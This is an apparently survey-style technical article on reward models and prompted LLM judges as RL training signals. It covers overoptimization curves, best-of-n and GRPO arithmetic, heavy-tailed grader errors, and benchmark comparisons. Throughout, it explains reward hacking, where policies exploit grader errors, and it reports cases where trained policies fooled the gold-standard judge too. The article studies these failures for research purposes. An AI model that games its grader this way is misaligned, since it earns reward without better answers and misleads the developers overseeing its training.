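# Small fine-tuned reward models and general frontier judges as training signals under optimization

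## Trained reward models, prompted judges and what it means to optimize against them

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly answers prompts, something scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When answers are easy to check, a short program can score them by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and even in mathematics a simple program can fail to recognize a correct answer because of how it is written. In these cases, developers use a second language model, called the *grader*, to score the answers of the model being trained, called the *policy*.

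A *specialized grader* is a model, usually a small one, that developers have fine-tuned on labelled judgments. A *general judge* is a general-purpose language model, often a very large one, that scores answers from written instructions, without training for the task. The small model takes far less compute to run over the millions of answers in a training run. It also often has higher *static accuracy*, which means it agrees more often with the reference labels on a fixed test set. But during training the policy drifts towards whatever answers earn a high score, and a grader that was right about answers like those in the test set may be wrong about the new ones.

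Training with graders grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. Much of what follows concerns versions of this recipe that replace human labels with AI labels, or the reward model with another kind of grader.

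### Two answers, three graders

Take the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and two candidate answers. Answer A explains in two plain sentences that yeast ferments sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. Answer B opens with a compliment, runs to three confident paragraphs and credits the swelling of the flour in a warm kitchen. A is right and B is wrong. (The scores in this example are invented.)

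The classic reward model is a *discriminative* grader: it outputs a number and writes nothing. It reads the prompt and one answer together, and a small extra layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single score. Its training data are comparisons, and the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If r is the score, the probability that A beats B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

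L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Suppose the model gives A 1.5 and B 0.3. The difference of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that A wins, and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.46, and training would push A's score up and B's down. As Lambert points out, only the difference affects the loss. Adding ten to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't measure whether an answer is right about yeast. If long, assured answers win most of the training comparisons, the model can lower the loss by rewarding length and assurance. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) name authoritative tone and formatting as examples of such easily learned shortcuts in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

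A *generative* grader writes its verdict as text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to compare two stories and write "A" or "B". One version writes the letter immediately and is trained to imitate the correct letter. The other writes its reasoning first and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final letter matches the label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

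A generative grader can score answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. Their reasoning graders first learned to imitate a larger judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as the squared error grows. If an answer's label is 7 and the grader writes 5, the reward is (81 − 4)/81, or about 0.95. A malformed score gets a reward of −1.

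The large general judge gets no such training, so everything specific to the task has to be in the prompt. Lambert reprints a well-known template from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. It instructs the judge to be impartial, to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, to disregard the order and length of the answers, to explain itself briefly, and to finish with a verdict in a fixed format. Length may still affect the verdict despite the instruction. Some developers add a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the particular question. For the bread question, the criteria might be whether the answer names yeast, names the gas, and avoids offering a false cause.

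#### From token probabilities to an expected score

Whole-number verdicts are coarse, and a grader that writes text has finer information available. Before a language model emits a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible digit. Suppose the judge's probabilities for answer A are 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, and for answer B 0.4 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.1 on 8. The likeliest digit is 7 for both, which makes a tie. The expected score, the sum

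s = Σ x · p(x)

over the possible scores x, is 7.1 for A and 6.7 for B. Liu and colleagues used this quantity as the reward for their policies, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one over the allowed scores, because it separates answers that the bare digit would leave level. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the same weighted sum to score evaluation tasks. For a yes-or-no verdict the equivalent is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no"; a sampled verdict, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) observes, discards most of the ranking information in that number.

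A generative grader of any size can supply an expected score if its user can see the probabilities of the possible ratings, but closed models may not show them all. The Gemini 2.5 Flash interface used in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the researchers substituted a tiny fixed value for any rating missing from the list. They also had to identify which digit was the score, since a judge that writes out its reasoning may write other digits first.

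### Three ways of applying pressure

Once a grader exists, there are several ways to push answers towards its high scores, and the experiments mostly use three.

In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers to the bread question, the grader scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is selected. The policy's weights don't change. If the grader slightly overrates polish, it may choose a beautifully written wrong answer, but only if the sample contains one, which is unlikely with n = 2 and probable with n = 1,000.

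*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (*GRPO*), which changes the policy's weights. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for the rest. A cap limits how much one update can gain by changing any single token's probability. If four answers about bread score 7.1, 6.7, 5.2 and 5.0, the average is 6.0, the standard deviation is about 0.91, and the adjusted rewards are roughly +1.2, +0.8, −0.9 and −1.1. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and Liu and colleagues used groups of 8.

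With this arithmetic, a grader that gives every answer in the group the same score provides no training signal, however accurate the score is. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a prompted judge whose score is one factor of the reward. This is one reason to prefer expected scores to whole digits. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the four answers are equally good but the grader scores one a few hundredths of a point higher for its nicer headings, that answer earns a full-sized reward.

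Graders that only compare answers can also provide rewards for GRPO. Liu and colleagues set each answer's reward to its win rate against the others in its group. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and their training took roughly six times as long as it did when answers were scored one at a time.

*Online DPO* needs nothing except a preference. DPO, direct preference optimization, is a loss function that trains a policy on pairs of answers without a numerical reward. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) for the probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy, and ρ(y) for the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). The loss for one pair is

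L = −log σ( β [ log ρ(y⁺) − log ρ(y⁻) ] ).

The DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with β log ρ in place of the score. Minimizing it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy, and β controls how close the policy stays to that starting policy. The standard, offline version trains on a fixed set of pairs. In the online version, the current policy writes two new answers to each prompt and the grader picks the winner, so the pairs change as the policy changes. Raychev and colleagues had the grader judge every pair in both orders and dropped the pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. DPO ignores margins, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

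#### KL divergence

All three methods move the distribution of answers away from where it began, and *KL divergence* measures how far. It is the average of log ρ(y) over many answers sampled from the optimized policy. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and about 1 if the policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were before training. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated directly from n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only 10 for n = 60,000.

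This literature uses KL divergence from the starting policy both to restrain training and to measure how far optimization has gone. To restrain training, the developer can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that answers the starting policy would rarely have written need a considerably higher reward to be worth learning. The developer can also cap the divergence, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), where the policy maximizes an imperfect reward while the divergence stays below a limit K. As a measure, KL divergence goes on the horizontal axis of a graph showing how quality changes during optimization. This works only within one method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against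 using it to compare methods. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

### How researchers detect reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through the grader's errors rather than through better answers. The grader's score rises in both cases, so detecting reward hacking requires a separate measure of quality. Human judgment is the natural choice, but it is expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs.

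Gao and colleagues avoided the expense with a synthetic experiment that most later work copies. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the *gold standard*, the stronger reference whose scores count as the truth in the experiment. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against one of the small models, using no scores from the large one, and afterwards scored the same outputs with both models. While the two scores rise together, the small model is working as intended. *Overoptimization* begins when the small model's score keeps rising but the gold score stalls or falls.

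Later experiments keep this setup but change the source of the gold reward. Liu and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, without fine-tuning it. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on votes for Reddit stories. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and related algorithms, used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold reward.

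A gold standard that is itself a model has its own errors, and optimization can exploit those too. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with 79% of the Reddit preferences on stories it had not trained on. They note that this figure comes from stories written by people and is little evidence of how well the model judges what a policy writes after hundreds of training steps, so they present their results as relative to this one reference. When they asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of outputs from rival policies, it split 42 to 38, too close to confirm or overturn the gold model's ranking.

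Shared errors are a worse problem. The small grader was trained on the gold model's labels, so it has probably picked up some of the gold model's mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake will raise both scores and appear to be improving. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained came to fool the gold standard as well as the grader, which the researchers discovered by reading the outputs. Diverging scores are therefore a fairly reliable sign of trouble, but when both scores rise, the answers may be better or the policy may be exploiting a shared mistake.

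Several of these experiments also use the large model as the gold standard, which makes it hard to compare small graders with large judges. The large model's scores are correct by definition, so the experiments cannot show how reliable they would have remained if the policy had been trained directly against them.

### What the comparison bundles together

"Small and specialized against large and general" sounds like one contrast. It contains at least five.

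| Difference | Small specialized grader, typically | Large general judge, typically | How the pairing can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to about 14 billion parameters | 100 billion or more, often undisclosed | Developers can fine-tune large models and prompt small ones |
| Fine-tuning | On labelled judgments, often from one domain | None for the task | A general judge may have met similar tasks in its earlier training |
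| Output format | A scalar score or a one-token verdict | Text that ends in a score or verdict | Small generative graders write text too |
| Reasoning | Often none | Usually some before the verdict | Small graders can learn to reason; a prompt can ask a large judge for a bare score |
| Reference answer | Common for answer checkers, absent for most preference models | Present only if the prompt includes it | Either kind can accept one |

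The last row is easy to overlook. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a reference answer as an optional input to any kind of reward model. Having one changes the grader's job considerably, because a grader given the correct explanation of rising dough only has to decide whether answer B matches it. Comparing a fine-tuned checker that has the solution with a frontier model that doesn't would therefore reveal little about the effect of size. Few studies directly compare small fine-tuned reward models with general frontier judges. Most vary one or two rows of the table and hold the others fixed, which makes the experiments cleaner but means the combined effect has to be inferred.

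Whichever row an experiment varies, three outcomes matter.

*Exploitability* is how much reward a policy can collect through the grader's errors. The usual evidence is the gap between the grader's score and the gold score late in training. For a grader that only accepts or rejects answers, the measure is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Comparing gaps across graders requires care because graders do not share a scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Raychev and colleagues computed separate ratings for each evaluator and warn against reading them as one scale. It is usually safer to compare the gold scores of policies trained against different graders.

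*Onset* is the training step, or the distance from the starting policy, at which overoptimization or exploitation begins. Developers can use it to judge how long a grader remains usable. Onset is distinct from exploitability, since a grader may work for a thousand steps and then fail completely, or go slightly wrong early and get no worse. Step counts are hard to compare across experiments because they depend on the learning rate, the number of answers per step and the policy.

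A grader *generalizes* if it stays accurate under *distribution shift*, when the questions or answers differ from those it was trained or tested on. A grader trained on chat might be given medical questions, or familiar questions with kinds of answers that didn't exist when its training data were collected. Optimization mostly causes the second kind of shift, because it changes the policy's answers but not the prompts. A grader can therefore do well on a benchmark of unfamiliar questions and still misjudge the bread answers that a policy has learned to write for it.

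## Why a score that agrees well with the truth can still fail when it is maximized

A grader's static accuracy is an average over a test set, and most answers in a test set are ordinary. Optimization favors the answers that the grader scores highest. If the grader's worst errors are among those answers, its average agreement with the truth poorly predicts the result of optimizing against it.

### One bad answer in a thousand

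Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Grader A's scores have the same mean and spread and correlate 0.9 with true quality, except on the one answer in 1,000 that is an exploit, which A scores +5 although its true quality is −3. Grader B is noisier, with a correlation of 0.8, but has no such exploits.

The exploit barely lowers A's overall correlation. The covariance between score and quality becomes 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × (5 × −3) = 0.884, and the two variances rise to 1.024 and 1.008, so the correlation is 0.884/√(1.024 × 1.008), or about 0.87. Anyone comparing the graders on a random test set would pick A. A test set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no exploit.

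In best-of-n selection, the highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.241. B's choices have an average true quality of 0.8 times those figures, or 1.41 at n = 16 and 2.59 at n = 1,000.

With A, everything depends on whether the sample contains an exploit. The chance that it doesn't is 0.999ⁿ, and then A picks the best-looking ordinary answer, worth 0.9 times the maximum on average. If the sample does contain an exploit, the exploit wins almost every time, because fewer than one ordinary answer in a million scores above +5. So A's choices are worth

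n = 16: 0.984 × 0.9 × 1.766 − 0.016 × 3 ≈ 1.52

n = 1,000: 0.368 × 0.9 × 3.241 − 0.632 × 3 ≈ −0.82

The table adds two sample sizes in between. Its KL divergences come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence | Chance of an exploit in the sample | A's score for its choice | True quality of A's choice | True quality of B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.41 |
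| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% | 2.51 | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 22.6% | 3.32 | 1.29 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63.2% | 4.35 | −0.82 | 2.59 |

A is the better grader up to about n = 45. The true quality of its choices peaks around n = 65 and falls below that of a random answer before n = 700, while A's scores keep rising.

(The KL formula is exact only when no two answers tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, which is what it is here, since the exploits all score +5. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence for policies that have between 10 and 10,000 equally likely answers. The exact value levels off as n grows, and the formula keeps rising.)

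B's noise removes a fixed fraction of the gain and never reverses it. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if a score is true quality plus independent normal noise, each extra point of score brings V/(V + N) extra points of quality on average, where V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the noise. That fraction is always positive, so a downturn requires a different kind of error, one that concentrates at the top of the score range.

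*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the expected true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, rising and then falling or falling and then rising. For a grader like A, this means there is a single best n, which a developer can estimate from the true scores of some answers.

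### Extreme scores and rare answers

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of its margin, so the true quality in the table would stay the same if A scored its exploits +50 instead of +5. A policy trained by reinforcement learning maximizes its average score, so the size of the error matters. With exploits scored at +50, writing them in 1% of answers instead of 0.1% would raise the policy's average score from 0.05 to 0.5. The KL divergence would be only 0.014, so a KL penalty would do little to prevent this.

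In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove conditions under which this happens. They model the grader's score as true quality plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which the average size of the error doesn't determine. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

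Their measurements are fairly reassuring about the catastrophic case. They had Starling 7B, an open reward model, score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. A judge that can only answer from 0 to 9 cannot have heavy tails. But independence probably fails in practice, as the researchers concede, and A's +5 error is bounded but still ruins best-of-1,000 selection.

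Reinforcement learning also differs from best-of-n in how it reaches rare answers. Best-of-n finds an exploit as soon as one appears in the sample. A policy gradient method such as GRPO raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its score and the average, so an exploit that makes up a thousandth of the answers gets a thousandth of the weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable answers, the policies trained on them stay close together for a given training time. The probability those answers can have shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so the theorem guarantees a delay but doesn't rule out divergence in a long run.

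The delay may also be shorter than the theorem suggests, because the proof covers only a single prompt and a simplified policy. In a real language model, answers share features, so rewarding a common, slightly flattering answer also raises the probability of rarer, more flattering ones.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall carefully. Their models are from the GPT-3 generation and their numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but later papers still use their curves. For the main runs, they used 90,000 training comparisons and a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and they optimized with best-of-n and with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

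With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each grader. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how strongly the grader's errors eat into it.

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b) and the best gold score is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1) and the best gold score is b·e^(a/b − 1). The decline is slower here, and the gain reaches zero when the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak.

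Forecasts of the onset are sensitive to small errors in the fitted a/b, because the location of the peak depends exponentially on that ratio. If a/b is really 3.3 but the fit gives 3.0, the actual peak is at a KL divergence 1.8 times the predicted one.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it cannot hold there, and they chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

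These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are less regular. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a 12-million-parameter grader scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the top answer was "A sponge", which is right. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a much higher grader score and a lower gold score. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

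#### Size and data

Larger graders held up better. In the best-of-n runs, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the grader's size. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of a fit all sizes, and only b fell as size increased. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to answers unlike those in the grader's training data, and interpret its decline as increasing robustness. All their graders had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so extending the trend from 3 billion parameters to a frontier judge not fine-tuned for the task would be a guess.

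The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size did little better than chance. With more, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 did much better. The constants a and b followed no simple pattern as the data grew.

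Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two graders with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. This finding is the best argument for static accuracy. Among graders of one family trained on labels from one source, static accuracy may well predict which will hold up longer under optimization. A fine-tuned scalar model and a prompted judge share neither a family nor a source of training labels.

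The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy rose less than that of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it made the gold score stop rising sooner without improving it at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

Quality can also rise and then fall when there is no separate grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests offline DPO and two similar losses on policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. When the loss allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a plain quadratic in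 d did about equally well. For DPO, how accurately the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

This failure occurs partly because a policy can minimize the loss on a finite set of comparisons while favoring answers outside that set. Suppose the data contain one comparison in which answer 1 beats answer 2 and another in which answer 2 beats answer 1. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two answers minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to an unseen answer 3.

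### What more comparisons can buy

If rare errors are the trouble, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune the small grader on more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, supplies the rule that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K for the policy, true performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The derivation assumes a large pool of possible answers whose true qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the pool is relevant to each prompt. The M comparisons are the only source of information about quality.

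The KL budget is one limit on how much a policy can gain. A policy within KL divergence K of one that chooses blindly can gain at most σ√(2K). This is the minimum of the bound K/t + tσ²/2, which holds for any positive t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ.

The amount of comparison data imposes a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. For every other answer, the best available guess is the average. The policy can therefore at best choose the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the maximum of N draws grows like √(2 log N). The precise ceiling is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two ceilings applies, and the researchers construct a dataset and a grader that come within a constant factor of that limit.

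Once K passes log(pM), further optimization yields no more improvement. The researchers therefore advise letting K grow at the same rate as log(pM). Doubling the data then justifies only log 2 ≈ 0.69 more KL divergence, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 graders of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For each grader, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest grader, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit stayed good when noise flipped about a third of the labels. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this grader show steeply diminishing returns but don't clearly establish the square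 root. The difference between √log M and log M was clearer for the larger graders.

This suggests that more comparisons are unlikely to fix a small grader. Raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling M again adds less than 3%.

The rule is provisional. The researchers trained no policies; they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Their larger datasets also contained more prompts, so volume and variety grew together. More fundamentally, the theory assumes the grader has no knowledge beyond the comparisons, whereas any pretrained model starts with a great deal. A general judge relies almost entirely on that prior knowledge, so the M in the formula doesn't describe it.

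The theory also assumes that nobody chooses comparisons based on the answers' quality. In the invented example, 10,000 random comparisons would include only about 20 exploits, too few to affect the training loss much. A developer who searched for exploits could label thousands of them, but the formula doesn't cover that case.

### Ranking and spread

A grader can distort every score without changing which answer best-of-n picks, as long as it keeps the answers in the right order. GRPO is nearly as insensitive to such distortion because it standardizes the scores within each group. For example, a judge that is two points too generous to every answer gives the same training signal as one that isn't. As *GRRM* (2026) points out for machine translation, GRPO needs the right order within each group, and a pair in the wrong order pushes the policy the wrong way. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the order,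 giving the top answer +2, the bottom one −2, and the rest equally spaced values in between. It claims that this improves training on tasks with no checkable answer.

Under ordinary GRPO, a grader that ranks answers correctly can still affect training if it distorts the gaps between their scores. If four answers have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the grader reports 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average rises from 2.5 to 4. The third answer is then below average instead of above it, so training makes it less likely.

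Shang and colleagues show that accurately rewarding a mediocre answer can slow a policy's progress toward a better one. In their setup, a policy chooses among one excellent answer (reward 1), one decent answer (0.8) and many bad ones (−1). When the decent answer starts out much more probable than the excellent one, training makes it more probable still and then stalls. The policy reaches the excellent answer sooner if the grader wrongly scores the decent one −1. They saw a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, one of them much easier at the start. The model could end up learning only the easy constraint when each earned half credit, but it could learn both when it got credit only for satisfying them together.

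A grader that gives four answers 7.02, 7.01, 7.00 and 6.99, in the right order, is perfectly accurate on them but provides very little training signal because the scores are so close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with *reward variance*, the variance of the grader's scores over the answers a policy is likely to write. The paper proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the grader's score, however accurate the grader is.

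The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, an existing reward model as the gold standard, and several graders put on a common scale. One grader was the gold model with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order, so its accuracy was 100%, and its reward variance was 0.11. A second grader, trained entirely on the policy's own answers, had an accuracy of 66% on such answers and a variance of 0.63. Training with the second grader raised the gold score considerably faster. For the first couple of epochs, a learned grader was even a better training signal than the unaltered gold score.

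This advantage was temporary because, although low variance slows learning, low accuracy eventually misdirects it. With longer training against the imperfect graders, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Models trained against accurate graders also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence.

Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with a method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of scores within each group. Dividing by the spread should undo much of the effect of uniformly compressed scores, but it can't restore differences lost to rounding, so a prompted judge that gives nearly every answer an 8 would still provide a poor training signal.

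Because order, spread and rarity all matter, a reward model's accuracy alone predicts little about how much a policy will improve when trained against it. Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against each of 13 public reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement in gold score it produced. They also tried versions of accuracy that don't penalize errors considered harmless under their theory. These usually predicted improvement better, but no rank correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative. The policy matters too. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against the same four public reward models, the reward model that produced the largest gain varied by policy.

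## How well fine-tuned graders judge answers and questions they were not trained on

Small fine-tuned graders often beat prompted models many times their size on benchmarks, which is the main argument for using them. But they can lose some of that lead on questions or answers that differ from their training data, even before any policy has learned to exploit them.

### Where small graders lead, and where they don't

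*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user questions that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. In five of its six domains, the grader has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. One of these domains, "precise instructions", covers constraints such as answering without the letter u. Another, "focus", pairs a good answer with three that stray from the question. The sixth domain, "ties", has questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, the grader should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

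| Grader | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (fine-tuned) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion parameters (fine-tuned) | 74.7 | 76.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
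| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (prompted) | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, an open reward model that outputs a single number, came first overall. Even the 3-billion-parameter version nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the 8-billion-parameter model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from focus, factuality and safety. Gemini was 12 points ahead in math, where a grader without a reference answer most needs to solve the problem itself. The table shows that a small grader could beat the frontier judges of its time, but it is weak evidence about the judges of late 2026, because all these models date from 2025 or earlier and general models have improved a great deal since.

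The prompted models also had some handicaps. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each model, one asking it to pick the best of four answers and one asking it to rate each answer separately, and reported the better result. When rating, the models often gave several answers the same score, which earned only partial credit. The wording of the prompt probably mattered too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 73.3% of the factuality questions right in the finished benchmark, even though the researchers had kept only questions for which it had picked the labelled answer as the most accurate of the four.

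A fine-tuned grader's strengths depend on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two different sets of comparisons. The grader trained on one set scored 92.3 on focus and 62.5 on factuality, while the grader trained on the other scored 76.2 on focus and 75.4 on factuality. A grader trained on both sets kept most of the first grader's strength on focus and most of the second's on factuality.

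Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that the frontier judges did better than the small graders. One part of their benchmark is 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the votes, and the best reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with 64.6%. Another part pairs a right and a wrong answer by the same model to the same question, which is closer to what a grader sees during training. On these pairs, Claude 3.5 was right 68% of the time, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model 64%, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model 69%.

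The averages hide large differences between subjects. On the coding pairs, the small grader was right 74% of the time and Claude 54%. On the math pairs, the small grader was right 68% of the time and Claude 86%. Claude's overall accuracy fell from 68% to 59% when the researchers replaced one well-known judging prompt with another, a bigger difference than the overall one between Claude and the small grader.

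### Four judges on each other's tests

Benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* test a grader on new questions, but the task is more or less the one it was trained to do. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) also varied the task in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They ran four judges, which other teams had fine-tuned from 2023 open models, on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores one answer at a time, and Auto-J can do both.

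| Judge | JudgeLM test, accuracy | PandaLM test, accuracy | Auto-J test, agreement | Prometheus test, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion parameters | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

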